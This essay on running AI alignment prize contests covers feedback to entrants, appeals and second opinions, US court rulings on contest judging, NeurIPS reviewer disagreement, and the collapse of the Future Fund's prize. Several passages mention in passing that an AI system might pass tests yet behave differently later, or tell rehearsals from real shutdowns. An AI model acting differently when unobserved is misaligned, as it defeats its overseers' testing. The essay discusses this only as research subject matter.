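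A comment such as "The essay needs more technical depth. A formal model would make it much stronger" would be misleading. A hurried judge could write it in good faith after sensing a problem but not identifying it. Ines then spends her summer holiday learning decision theory and builds a model that treats rehearsals and real shutdowns as the same event. Her essay still has the same gap, and she would have been better off with no feedback.

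A judge can catch most comments like this by asking whether an entrant who followed the advice would have scored higher. If the answer is "probably not", it is safer to give only the score.

### Feedback before the deadline

Feedback that arrives before the deadline can improve the entry, so the sponsor gets better work for its prize money. After the decision, feedback can improve only the author's later work. That may help the field a lot, but the contest gains nothing from it unless there is another round.

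*Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017), which set out the original rules, said that the organisers might comment on early entries "to allow improvement". Scott Garrabrant entered a taxonomy of the ways that optimising for a proxy can defeat the real goal. An organiser replied that the easiest improvement would be a simple real-world example in each section. Readers suggested examples, and Garrabrant thanked them when he added an outline. He won first prize, but he added the outline after the deadline, so it is unclear whether the advice affected the result. When another entrant, John Maxwell, asked whether he could keep revising after the deadline, the organisers asked him for a frozen copy, in fairness to the others.

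The clearest case of a comment improving an entry came from a reader. Alexander Turner, who was working on alignment in his spare time, had proposed "whitelisting", which would allow an AI system to make only the kinds of change on an approved list. The alignment researcher Abram Demski commented that the most damning fault seemed to be clinginess: the system would also try to stop other people from changing things. Turner found a solution in about five hours on a flight, then spent three more formalising it and another five on presentation. He received a prize in the third round for work that included the result. Turner described this in the discussion under Mowshowitz and colleagues' announcement of the fourth-round results. Demski's comment worked because it identified one fault and ranked it above the others, so Turner knew what to work on.

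The organisers did not give feedback to everyone. One entrant, Berick, asked for comments after the first round, and an organiser said he hadn't sent any because the entry had arrived close to the deadline. The organiser emailed comments that day. Another losing entrant asked in the same thread and also got an email. A third said that people are more likely to get feedback if they ask. Giving feedback on request favours confident people, and newcomers may not know that they are allowed to ask. A tick box for requesting feedback on the entry form would solve most of this.

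Entering early also had a disadvantage, because entries to this contest had to be public and later entrants could read an early one and build on it. One commenter on the original rules pointed this out and proposed that the judges give the earlier author some of the credit. Without such a rule, an entrant who posts in the first week gets advice but also gives rivals two months to use the idea.

Judges who coach entrants also create a fairness problem. Mowshowitz and Slepnev were judges as well as organisers, although Christiano made the final decision. A judge who suggests a change and then sees it in the final version is likely to think the entry has improved. Somebody who won't score the entries could give the advice instead, or judges could give everyone the same advice, as Slepnev did almost by accident.

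Slepnev had sent many feedback emails during the first round and noticed that he was mostly repeating himself. Three days after the second round opened, he published his recurring point as *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018). It compares alignment to building a bridge from one bank of a river. Mathematics and computer science are materials on the near bank, which people understand well enough to build with. Desire, empathy and respect are on the far bank. An entrant who proposes to make AI safe by giving it empathy is relying on something nobody can build yet. Training a neural network to imitate empathy doesn't help much, because the imitation could pass many tests and still behave differently later.

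This feedback was a stock reason with an explanation. It reached people who had not entered the first round, and they had more than two months to act on it. If a sponsor sends the same comment to twenty entrants, the comment probably belongs in the next round's rules.

### Why entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell

The number of entries fell from each round to the next, and the organisers strengthened their promise of feedback only in the last one.

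| Round | What the organisers said about feedback | Entries | Entries per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | they may comment on early entries | over 40 | over 20 |
| 2 | the same, though volume may limit it | 37 | 15 |
| 3 | the same | 12 participants | 5 |
| 4 | they will try to comment on all early entries | 10 | 2 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) first gave the warning about volume when they announced the first-round winners. Mowshowitz and Slepnev made the stronger promise in July 2018, when they opened the fourth round and limited each participant to one entry. By then participation had fallen by about two thirds. The fourth round lasted more than twice as long as the third but drew fewer entries.

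In the discussion after the last round, people offered several explanations. One participant guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could write. This participant had felt the same in the second round. Slepnev thought the novelty had worn off and the prize offered too little money and prestige. Others had stopped paying attention because the winners seemed to be people who already worked on alignment and would have done the work anyway. One commenter could not find a winner on the list whose full-time project was something other than alignment, but Turner replied that he was one.

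Another reader doubted that the decline would have continued, since each entry has a better chance of winning when there are fewer of them. The chance of winning had risen from about one in seven in the first round to four in ten in the last. Slepnev answered that winning also carries less prestige when there are fewer entries, and that this mattered more than the money.

Nobody in the discussion mentioned feedback, or the lack of it, as a cause. Feedback could have encouraged people to keep entering or led them to stop. If beginners left because they compared their drafts with polished winners, a note that one repair would make their draft competitive might have kept them. But in most of his emails, Slepnev told people that their approach rested on something nobody understood. A sensible person might read that and stop entering, which would save time for both entrants and judges.

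The decline therefore doesn't show whether feedback works, because several other things changed between rounds and there was no similar contest without feedback for comparison. The fourth round drew ten entries. Without the stronger promise it might have drawn five or 15, so the promise could have doubled participation or reduced it. The organisers knew who had received comments and who had entered again, but they did not publish this. Mowshowitz asked people to remind him if he didn't write up the lessons of the prize within a month. They reminded him several times, and one of them later looked for the post and couldn't find it.

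A fair test would be to send comments to a random half of the losing entrants and count how many from each half enter again. This would be difficult with as few losing entries as the first round had, about 36. Suppose 9 of the 18 people who got comments entered again, and only 3 of the 18 who got none. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Several sponsors would have to pool their results to detect a difference smaller than threefold.

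Slepnev instead concluded from the discussion that a contest for the best work suits beginners badly, because they need gradual rewards more than a single high-stakes decision. He suggested a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others replied that experienced mentors were the scarcest people in the field. Written feedback is limited by the same shortage, since a comment like Demski's has to come from someone who knows the subject well.

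### Contests that begin with a short entry

AI Alignment Awards tried to make feedback part of the contest by first asking entrants for no more than 500 words. If an entry was promising, the organisers would often ask for something longer. An organiser explained that starting with a short entry would save people time, because they would get feedback on the idea before they formalised it or ran experiments.

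Asking for a short essay first could save entrants a lot of time. Suppose a short essay takes one day and a full proposal takes 20 days. If all 118 entrants wrote full proposals, they would spend 2,360 days in total. If they all wrote short essays and the judges invited 20 of them to write full proposals, the total would be 518 days, and the other 98 would each spend one day instead of 20.

But entrants have to know about the second stage. Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, read the contest's website and official rules and took it for a 500-word essay contest with student judges. In the discussion under AI Alignment Awards' announcement, he warned that calling this a research contest might offend actual researchers. After the organiser explained the contest, it looked more useful to him, and he urged the organisers to say on the home page, if that was indeed the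 plan, that the essay was often only the first step, that it would lead to direct feedback, and that most of the money would go to people who had done significant research beyond it. An entrant who didn't know this might try to fit a whole theory on one page, or decide that a serious idea didn't belong there.

It is hard to tell how well the design worked. AI Alignment Awards published a judge's comment on each of the seven final winners, but these comments don't show how many other entrants received any feedback on their 500 words. The design also directs feedback to people whose ideas already look promising. This uses judges' time efficiently, but it does little for someone like Ines if her first page doesn't impress them.

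Grant-makers face the same choice. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed more than 800 applications for its Alignment Project and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and it has announced 60 grantees. About 40 teams therefore got help but no grant, and some 700 applicants were turned down before help was available.

Harms reported a more informal version of this feedback. He received over 100 applications in his first round and made eight grants. Several of the successful applicants returned with "significantly better ideas" after he gently turned down their early proposals. This is encouraging, but he did not report how many others revised their proposals and failed again, and some of the eight might have improved their ideas without him.

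He also gave some unsuccessful applicants feedback that takes only one sentence. In *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* (Harms, 2026), he wrote that he thought many more applicants deserved funding than he could afford. He advised many of them to apply again through Lightcone Commons, a platform where other funders would see their proposals. An applicant who hears this knows that the budget was the problem and that the idea is worth pursuing. A prize judge could likewise tell Ines that her essay was good enough to send to a journal.

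### Experiments in design contests

Researchers have studied feedback more carefully in commercial logo contests. A company describes what it wants, freelance designers submit drafts, and the company pays for the one it likes best. Designers can enter repeatedly, so feedback during the contest can affect what they submit next.

Wooten and Ulrich (2017), in *Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback*, ran six design contests on two websites. Designers got no feedback, random feedback, or directed feedback that reflected the quality of their work. Random feedback is a good control because designers can see that someone is paying attention but learn nothing reliable about their designs. Directed feedback was associated with more participation and better designs on average. However, the experiment was small, with six contests divided among three treatments, and a better average doesn't necessarily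 benefit a sponsor who pays for the best entry.

*Performance feedback in competitive product development* (Gross, 2017) used far more data, from 4,294 logo contests, and found that feedback reduced participation but improved later designs. Both effects occur because designers learn from a low rating that they will probably lose, and also what the company dislikes.

The effect on the number of excellent entries depends on which change is larger. If *N* people enter and each has a probability *q* of producing something excellent, the expected number of excellent entries is

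*N* × *q*

If 40 people enter and each has a 5% chance of producing a high-quality idea, the sponsor can expect two such ideas. If feedback drives away ten entrants but raises the chance to 8% for the rest, the sponsor can expect 2.4. If the chance rises only to 6%, the expected number falls to 1.8, and the sponsor would have done better to give no feedback. Gross could not tell directly from his data which effect was larger, so he estimated designers' cost of effort and simulated the contests under different feedback policies. The simulations suggested that, on balance, feedback increases the number of high-quality ideas.

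The two studies reached different conclusions about participation, possibly because they measured it at different moments. Dargahi (2016) asked designers to choose between hypothetical contests, collected data from the design site 99designs, and concluded that feedback makes people more likely to take part. Perhaps the prospect of feedback attracts entrants and a bad rating then drives some of them away, in which case a sponsor would see more people start but fewer persist.

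Losing some entrants need not matter if the others work harder. The American Marketing Association's *3 strategies to make innovation tournaments more successful* (2019) describes a survey of innovation executives at 1,519 firms, 516 of which had run an online tournament for ideas. The quality of ideas depended much more on how often people returned to view and update them than on the number of ideas or participants. Executives reported these results themselves, and about commercial ideas, so the survey is weak evidence about essays on AI, but it is a reason not to judge the AI Alignment Prize only by its falling number of entries.

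Much of this transfers poorly to conceptual entries. A company can rate a logo at a glance and a designer can produce another the same afternoon, whereas a judge may need an hour to find the flaw in an essay's argument and the author may need weeks to fix it. Logo contests also exist to satisfy the client's taste, so a designer who learns and follows that taste has done the job. An entrant who does the same in an alignment prize may only be repeating what the judge already thinks.

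All these contests also gave feedback while entrants could still revise and win, whereas Miller asked for a reaction after the contest was over. The results therefore support replying to early drafts more than they support his request. The discouragement would have mattered less to him, since he had already lost and wanted to improve the essay anyway.

### Arguments over comments, and entries written to please

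Slepnev's post shows that even careful advice can mislead when it is short. A reader pointed out that "black box" can mean either a part whose behaviour nobody can predict, or a part whose contents nobody can read but whose behaviour people can guarantee by proving something about how it learns. Slepnev agreed that such guarantees were possible, though very hard to get, and said he would welcome any progress towards them. An entrant already working on them could easily have read his original advice and given up.

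The post also drew the kind of argument that sponsors fear. An entrant replied at length that engineers often plan a large system before they know how to build every part, so an unexplained part is no objection to an early design. He added that contests might be especially good for such planning, because academic journals prefer to publish work on individual parts. Slepnev answered that alignment was more like basic science than software development. He wrote that he judged entries by whether they advanced his understanding of alignment, and that the entrant's submission had begun with several real steps but then spent many pages on a design that did not advance it.

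This exchange took time but was worth having. In the original rules, the organizers had asked for novel ideas and warned that judging would be subjective. After an entrant argued with one of the judges, the judge stated what he was looking for and suggested telling future contestants to advance the frontier of understanding "by one inch" instead of trying to solve the whole problem. Because the argument was public, he only had to have it once, instead of perhaps with ten people by email. A sponsor that doesn't have time for such discussions can send comments and say in advance that it won't discuss them, as many teachers do with marked essays.

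Some evidence supports the worry that applicants will try to please the judges. Harms published his views on corrigibility and his methods for choosing grants. He expected some applicants to exploit this, and some seemed to. He became suspicious of people who cited his framework but showed little sign of having read it, and guessed that their AI agents had told them what to say. He had also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a second opinion on each application, and in two cases it gave credit for references to his work that he considered superficial. He still thought openness was worth the risk.

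These applicants were copying views that anyone could read. Private comments give their recipients an added advantage, which is another reason to publish advice that applies to many people. As with published reasons, comments on an essay's reasoning are harder to exploit than comments on its conclusion. If a judge tells Ines that her system might behave differently outside rehearsals, she can satisfy him only by dealing with the problem.

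## Appeals and second opinions

Comments might show Ines that a judge misread her essay, but she would have to appeal to win the prize. Her chances would depend on what she thinks went wrong. She could appeal on procedure, for example by saying that the sponsor lost her essay, that a screener excluded it for being under 500 words when it was longer, or that a judge was a close friend of a rival. If she accepts that the judges followed the rules but thinks they made the wrong choice, her appeal would be on merit.

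Someone who knows nothing about AI can settle most appeals on procedure by checking the upload record, counting words, or asking a judge about personal ties to entrants. Appeals on merit have no such evidence. If the prize were for the best benchmark score, the sponsor could rerun the test. With a conceptual entry, the sponsor can only ask someone else to read it, which produces another opinion of the same kind as the first.

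Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest mainly judged entries by how much they changed the judges' beliefs, which makes appeals even harder. A judge who already accepted Ines's argument might give her a 2, while one who had never heard it might give her an 8. Both scores would be accurate, so an appeal would have no mistake to correct.

Some complaints about merit can be settled by checking the entry. If a judge writes that Ines never considers whether a system could tell rehearsals from real shutdowns, anyone can open her essay and find the two pages she spends on the question. An entrant for the ELK prize could likewise argue that the published counterexample did not apply to her proposal. But entrants can point to such mistakes only if they know the judges' reasons, so a sponsor that gives no reasons prevents this kind of appeal even if its rules allow it.

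### The Future Fund's second panel

The Future Fund refused to hear appeals but planned a second opinion that would have served part of the same purpose. Beckstead and colleagues announced a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events over the short term. Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose the panellists, who would judge independently of the fund.

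The panel would read a selection of the entries that had many upvotes or nominations. It would consider whether any entrant without a prize would have won if the forecasters had been running the contest, for example because the essay had shifted their probabilities far enough. If so, the panel would recommend a prize, which the fund would pay. In the categories worth $500,000 to $1.5 million, the extra prize would be at least $200,000, for at most one entrant on each of the three propositions. The panel could also recommend extra prizes in the smaller categories.

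The panel of forecasters was mainly a check on the fund's motives. Beckstead and colleagues accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that it had been a mistake. They compared the forecasters to a "lay jury" and hoped that people who distrusted the fund would enter anyway. Any extra prize would be added to the others, so the panel could reward a losing entry without reducing the other prizes.

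The panel would have missed the same entries that the fund's own judges overlooked, and those entrants could not ask for a review. The panel also could not take a prize away from an essay that had won by pandering to the fund's views.

The panel's own starting beliefs raised another problem. Beckstead published his probabilities, but the announcement gave none for the forecasters. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, where he put it at 15%. An excellent essay arguing for 3% would hardly move them, because they already agreed with it, yet it might be one that should have persuaded the fund but didn't. To recognize it, the forecasters would have to judge whether it should have persuaded somebody who started at 15%, rather than report whether it had changed their own minds.

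Readers also disagreed about whether superforecasters were the right judges. The commenter rgb thought the panel was a credible sign of good faith, but warned that outsiders might think the fund had made up the word "superforecaster". Guy Raveh expected any use of superforecasters to put outsiders off. He doubted that anyone could be predictably good at reasoning under uncertainty in fields where they had no expertise. David Thorstad suggested putting a superforecaster on the main judging panel, after checking that this person was less worried about AI than most effective altruists.

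Raveh's doubt would be decisive if the forecasters had been asked to say when AGI will arrive. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions. But a jury can know less than the experts who testify, as long as it can follow an argument and has no stake in the answer. A good forecasting record is some evidence that a jury can follow an argument. Thorstad's suggestion would have brought a sceptic in before the decision, when the outcome is easier to change, though one sceptic can be outvoted.

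Nobody found out how the panel would have worked, because FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, while the contest was still open.

### Open Philanthropy's rules on disputes

Open Philanthropy had no second panel in 2023, and its decisions were final. As far as the law allowed, entrants also gave up any claim over lost, late or misdirected entries and over human error in running the contest. If a fault in the contest's software had deleted Ines's essay, she would probably have had no claim, even though this is the simplest procedural ground for one.

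An entrant who still wanted to pursue a dispute had to do so individually, either in a small claims court or before an arbitrator, a private judge whose ruling binds both sides. JAMS, an arbitration company, would administer the case under California law. The entrant could demand relevant documents and take part by telephone or in writing, and would not have to pay Open Philanthropy's costs if they lost. The arbitrator would have to give a short written explanation of the decision, which most losing entrants did not get from the contest.

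Entrants could opt out of arbitration and keep the right to sue, but only by sending a letter to San Francisco by certified mail or courier within 60 days of entering. For someone who entered on the last day, 31 May, that period ended on 30 July. The judges were not due to finish until about 31 August, so every entrant had to decide whether to keep the right to sue before the results were known.

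The arbitrator had to follow the official rules, so the most promising complaints would concern steps the rules plainly required. An arbitrator could check whether every good-faith essay reached the second round, whether the first round was blind, whether judges scored both criteria, and whether a winner lived with an employee. It would be much harder to persuade an arbitrator that a 6 should have been an 8. A complaint about a judge's friendship with a rival would fall in between. Open Philanthropy had no rule on when judges must withdraw, so Ines would have to argue bad faith rather than a broken rule.

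Even a proven breach might bring Ines little money. If the judges had skipped her essay, she could not show that it would have been one of the six winners. Dividing the $225,000 in prizes equally among 135 entries gives about $1,700, a rough value for her lost chance. A small claims court suits that sum better than an arbitration over documents and judging records.

### What US courts have decided

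American courts usually enforce clauses that make contest judges' decisions final, even when the judging was rough. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, offered $50,000 for the best way to block robocalls (automatic sales calls with a recorded message). It published three weighted criteria and promised that an expert panel would judge "all submissions". An administrator passed 268 of the nearly 800 submissions to the judges, who decided to consider only the ones that filtered calls, about 115. The judges scored seven numerically and split the prize between two.

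David Frankel had proposed tracing the calls to their source. He got no score and sued for breach of contract. Judge Thomas Wheeler dismissed the case in *Frankel v. USA* (2015). By entering, Frankel had agreed to accept the judges' decisions, and a court could overturn them only for fraud, bad faith, gross mistake or irregularity. Frankel conceded he had no evidence of any of these. Wheeler added that letting the claim proceed would invite every other participant to challenge the result.

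The appeal court agreed, according to Justia's case summary, *Frankel v. United States* (2016). When Frankel's lawyer argued that the contest judges had misapplied the rules, one appeal judge replied, "the problem is you can't challenge the judge's interpretation of the rules," according to the law firm Klein Moynihan Turco (2016).

Under the ruling in Frankel's case, publishing criteria and their weights in advance does not by itself give every entrant an enforceable right to a score. Ines would have a somewhat better argument than Frankel, because Open Philanthropy explicitly promised that judges would score every good-faith entry. The government's defence against Frankel was partly that no FTC rule guaranteed each entry a score.

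State courts use much the same exceptions. An opinion in *Johnson v. New York Daily News* (1983) lists four earlier decisions and calls the principle "undeniable". In *Giunto v Florida Coca Cola Bottling Co*, a Florida court considered the same principle when a contestant disputed a judge's ruling on his attempt. *You Might Be a Winner*, a guide from the law firm Verrill, adds that a decision may fail if it does not follow the official rules. Frankel's case suggests, however, that courts will leave judges a lot of room to decide what following the rules means.

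"Gross mistake" is also narrower than it sounds. Wheeler relied on older cases in which the mistake had to be bad enough to imply bad faith or a failure to use honest judgment. A tired judge's honest misreading of an essay probably wouldn't qualify.

A sponsor can lose this protection by hiding the terms. Reed Smith's *Reliance on sweepstakes official rules to avoid litigation requires publication* draws that lesson from a promotion whose winner disputed whether the official rules, including their arbitration clause, applied to him.

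Arbitrators sometimes overrule contest judges. Mike Lindell, who runs MyPillow, offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that his data did not come from the 2020 US election. Robert Zeidman submitted a report showing that the files were not the recordings of internet traffic Lindell had claimed they were. The contest's judges rejected it, but three arbitrators awarded him the money. Sentinel Colorado reported that a district judge upheld the award, although he called the rules a "poorly written contract".

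An appeal court then reversed the decision in July 2025. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify 'Manifest Disregard' as a Standard* (2026) explains that the arbitrators had demanded data in a particular format, which the official rules did not mention. The appeal court concluded that the arbitrators had rewritten the contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026. On 12 August, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *In Re Lindell Management LLC Litigation* (2026), the district court cancelled the award and sent the dispute back to the same arbitrators.

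Zeidman's dispute was better suited to appeal than most disputes over alignment prizes would be, because experts can examine a file and determine its format. He has still spent years in litigation without a final answer. An arbitrator in an essay contest would have to follow the official rules just as closely, while applying a criterion that depends on what happened in a judge's mind.

### How far independent panels disagree

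In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested whether a second panel would reach the same decisions as the first. Each time, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees, which reviewed them independently.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two reviews by separate committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
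| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | – | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on about three quarters of the papers, but this looks better than it is, because both rejected most of what they read. In 2021 a committee accepted about 22.7% of papers on average. If two committees had each accepted that share by drawing lots, they would have disagreed on

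2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 35%

of them. The real figure was 23%, so the committees did better than a lottery but were closer to one than to perfect agreement.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023), which analyses the second experiment, suggests that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary. NeurIPS (2021) found especially strong disagreement about which papers deserved a featured talk, or "spotlight". More than half of the papers that one committee chose for a spotlight were rejected by the other. Prizes are more selective than that conference. Open Philanthropy's judges, for example, rewarded about 4% of essays. Machine learning papers also contain proofs and experiments that reviewers can check, while a conceptual entry may have neither. Two independent panels in an alignment prize might easily choose lists with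 little overlap, although judges from one office would probably agree more.

The chairs of the 2014 conference returned to their data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective, meaning that it came from the reviewer's own opinion and not from anything that reviewers saw in common. If that held for a prize, and *n* judges scored an essay independently, the share of the variation in their average score that reflected a common view would be

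*n* / (*n* + 1)

The share is a half with one judge, two thirds with two and four fifths with four, so a second judge helps considerably and each further judge helps less.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, since judges who ranked essays by length would agree perfectly without assessing the arguments. The program chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. They found a correlation among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, but none among accepted papers. The reviewers had apparently been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. If prize judges are similar, entrants have more reason to trust the early rounds than the choice between a winner and a near miss.

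### A different verdict does not prove a mistake

If Ines appeals and a new panel thinks her essay should win, that doesn't by itself show that the first panel was wrong. In the 2021 experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, even though the paper hadn't changed and neither committee had any special authority. If the committees had worked in the opposite order, the rejection would have looked like the correction.

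Only losers appeal, which adds a further bias. Half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other, yet a contest that gives losers a fresh panel gives them another chance to get lucky and lets winners keep their prizes without a second reading.

A second score is still useful evidence, and it makes sense to combine it with the first. If winning takes a 7, and Ines got 5 from the first panel and 8 from an equally qualified second one, her average is 6.5 and she still loses. Replacing the 5 with the 8 would discard half the evidence because she disliked the first result.

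The reasons for a verdict can reveal mistakes that the verdict alone can't. NeurIPS showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In some cases one committee had found a serious fault that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. Anyone can confirm such mistakes once someone points them out. In other cases the paper was borderline, or expert reviewers simply disagreed. The chairs stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of responses and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. NeurIPS suggested that opinions are hard to change once formed, and that different borderline papers appeal to different people.

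The first explanation is a reason not to send an appeal back to the judge who made the decision. The second is a reason to ask a new reader for an argument as well as a score. The sponsor can check an argument such as "the first judge says this assumption is false, but it is the definition in the second paragraph", whereas "I liked it more" shows only that readers differ, which the sponsor should already expect.

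### The time that appeals would take

No alignment prize has published figures on formal appeals, so any estimate of the work they involve depends on assumptions. If one in ten of the 129 losing entries in Open Philanthropy's contest had led to an appeal, and each appeal had taken two hours, the roughly 13 appeals would have taken about 26 hours in total. If one in ten of those appeals had succeeded, about one decision would have changed.

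129 × 0.1 = 12.9 appeals

12.9 × 2 hours ≈ 26 hours

12.9 × 0.1 ≈ 1.3 reversals

Each reversal would take 20 hours of work, however many people appeal, because that figure is the hours per appeal divided by the success rate. The total hours would rise with the number of appeals. If half the losing entrants appealed, which is quite possible when an appeal is free and the smallest prize is $25,000, the work would take 129 hours, more than three working weeks.

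The assumed success rate may be too high if success means a prize. Only 4.4% of all entries won initially, and at that rate each reversal would take 45 hours. At the NeurIPS rate of 14.9%, it would take about 13 hours, but many of those reversals would reflect only a different reader's taste. Additional prizes could also cost much more than the reading. If each reversal led to an extra $25,000, the expected bill would be about $32,000.

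Restricting appeals to procedure and factual mistakes about what an essay contains would greatly reduce the work. Someone could spend ten minutes on each of the 13 appeals, checking whether it described an error that could have affected the result. If three did, and each took two hours to investigate, the total would be about eight hours.

The sponsor could then spend the other 18 hours giving the essays closest to the bar a second reading before the decision, while the prize money is still available. A merit appeal gives that extra reading only to people who complain, whereas this would also help near misses whose authors are too shy or too busy to appeal.

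### What a successful appeal should bring

The remedy should depend on the error. If Open Philanthropy had failed to upload Ines's essay to the judges' folder and discovered this in July, it could have added the essay then. If a screener had miscounted the essay's words, it could have gone to the next round. Corrections like these affect other entrants only by adding a legitimate competitor, but they become much harder to make once the winners know they have won.

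If a judge had a conflict of interest or based the score on a clear misreading, someone else should read the essay without seeing that score. The result may well be the same, but Ines would still have got what the rules promised her, an impartial reading by someone who understood her essay.

Sometimes the error is discovered after the sponsor has announced the winners. Frankel wanted the whole prize or else a rerun of the contest, according to the FTC's brief, as reported in Government Executive's *How the Government's Quest to Block Robocalls Ended Up In Court* (2016). Giving him the whole prize would have meant treating two winners as if they had lost, though they had done nothing wrong. Rerunning the contest would have meant asking hundreds of people to compete again because of a dispute over one entry.

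An extra prize avoids both problems. NeurIPS took a similar approach in its 2021 experiment, accepting a paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. This added 92 papers to the conference. NeurIPS rejected four others for such a flaw, even though one committee had accepted them. A conference can make room for another paper more easily than a sponsor can find another $25,000. But Open Philanthropy had reserved the right to increase the number of prizes, so it could have added one to correct a serious mistake without changing its rules.

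When the disagreement is only about merit, publishing a dissent is usually the better remedy. A judge who thinks Ines should have won could say so in a paragraph and link to her essay, as one of AI Impacts' judges did for a runner-up. Ines would get no money, but people would read her argument, and nobody would have to treat the second opinion as the correct one.

### Complaining in public

Entrants who have no formal appeal can complain on a forum, as the Manifund entrant did. Beckstead and colleagues at the Future Fund even asked people to post questions there as comments, and did not plan to answer individual questions by email. This takes a sponsor little effort, and everyone with the same question can read the answer.

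Public comment works best for the same complaints that a formal appeal handles well. AI Alignment Awards replaced its outdated rules after a reader's comment. Geoffrey Miller asked for the judges' opinion of his essay, a request that would have taken much longer to answer, and got no reply in the thread.

Public complaint also favours people who are confident, well known on the forum and not hoping for a grant from the same sponsor. Complaining before the result carries a further risk, because Open Philanthropy could disqualify anyone it judged to be acting in "an unsportsmanlike or disruptive manner". The clause was probably meant for cheats, but a cautious entrant might keep quiet until the judging was over, which is too late for the simplest corrections.

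A sponsor could avoid most of this by providing an email address for procedural complaints, setting a deadline of two weeks after the result, and having one person who had not judged the entries answer the complaints. Ines could then report a failed upload without involving people who might later decide whether to fund her.

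## Rules changed and contests cancelled after work has begun

An appeal can't help entrants if the sponsor can no longer pay. In November 2022, seven weeks into a three-month contest, the Future Fund lost its staff and money within two days, leaving nobody to judge the entries.

### The end of the Future Fund's contest

Beckstead and colleagues opened the contest on 23 September 2022 and gave entrants until 23 December. Under the stated terms, the fund could change the rules as it liked until 7 October. For the remaining eleven weeks, it could only clarify them where they were unclear or had "wacky unintended results".

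The fund probably made at least one change in the first two weeks. Beckstead had asked readers what might make the contest fail and said he would fix what he could. On 24 September a reader objected that entrants could publish only on three named forums. Under the current version of the announcement, entrants can also use a form to submit work published elsewhere.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September 2022 | the Future Fund opens its contest |
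| 7 October 2022 | last day for changing the rules |
| 10 November 2022 | the fund's staff resign |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 21 November 2022 | Open Philanthropy promises a new contest |
| 8 December 2022 | Open Philanthropy confirms that work published since 23 September will count |
| 23 December 2022 | the original deadline passes |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy publishes its questions, prizes and criteria |
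| 31 May 2023 | the new deadline |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy names six winners |

The staff resigned on a Thursday, Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. They apologised to grantees and gave them an email address for questions, but did not mention the contest.

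On 11 November, a reader called Remmelt asked in a comment on the contest announcement whether anyone would still evaluate the entries. Two days later, when the contest no longer had judges, another reader posted a long attack on its assumptions and asked what the judges would think of an essay along those lines.

Beckstead eventually added a note at the top of the announcement. Writing "purely in a personal capacity", he said he no longer worked at the fund and it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes. This was the closest thing to a cancellation notice, but Beckstead had no authority to cancel the contest. When Open Philanthropy stepped in, it could say only that the contest was probably not going ahead.

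### What entrants lost

Jordan Arel had spent about two weeks researching the arguments on AI risk and planned to spend another five on research and writing. On 13 November, in *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) asked how likely another funder was to step in, so that he could plan. Somebody set up a prediction market on the question. Geoffrey Miller replied that he had been wondering too, since he had spent quite a bit of time drafting an essay.

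Others had already finished their essays. The Effective Altruism Forum's list of posts for the contest, *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), includes a 47-minute read that its author posted nine days before the staff resigned. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists several essays that drew around a hundred comments or more. In one of them, porby argued that strong general AI was coming soon.

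Porby later explained that the essay took about a week that would otherwise have gone to business unrelated to AI, and that it was extremely unlikely to have been written without a prize or some other payment. This is evidence that prize money can bring about new work. Readers got the essay, but porby did not win the later contest either and received nothing for it.

Most entrants would not have won, so the cancellation usually deprived them only of a chance at a prize. But they had decided how much work to do based on that chance. Early notice reduces the amount of work wasted. Arel had worked for two weeks when he found out, and would have lost seven weeks of work if the fund had said nothing until the deadline.

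### Open Philanthropy's replacement

On 21 November Open Philanthropy announced that it would run its own contest in early 2023, because it did not want entrants' work to go to waste and wanted to encourage more of it. It said this was a new contest, not a continuation, with less money, different judges and a different way of defining a winning entry. It could not yet give amounts or a deadline.

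Readers, including Basil Halperin, who later shared a first prize, immediately asked whether essays they had already published would be eligible. Jason Schukraft confirmed on 8 December that anything published since 23 September, the day the old contest began, would be. In the two and a half weeks before he confirmed this, a careful entrant had a reason to hold back research that the sponsor wanted people to read, because publishing it before the new contest opened might make it ineligible.

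The Future Fund had firmly promised only its six smallest prizes, and it could award fewer of those if somebody won a larger one, so the difference in size between the original and its replacement is smaller than it looks.

| Place | Future Fund's guaranteed minimum | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2nd | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3rd | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| 4th | $15,000 | $37,500 |
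| 5th | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 6th | $15,000 | $25,000 |
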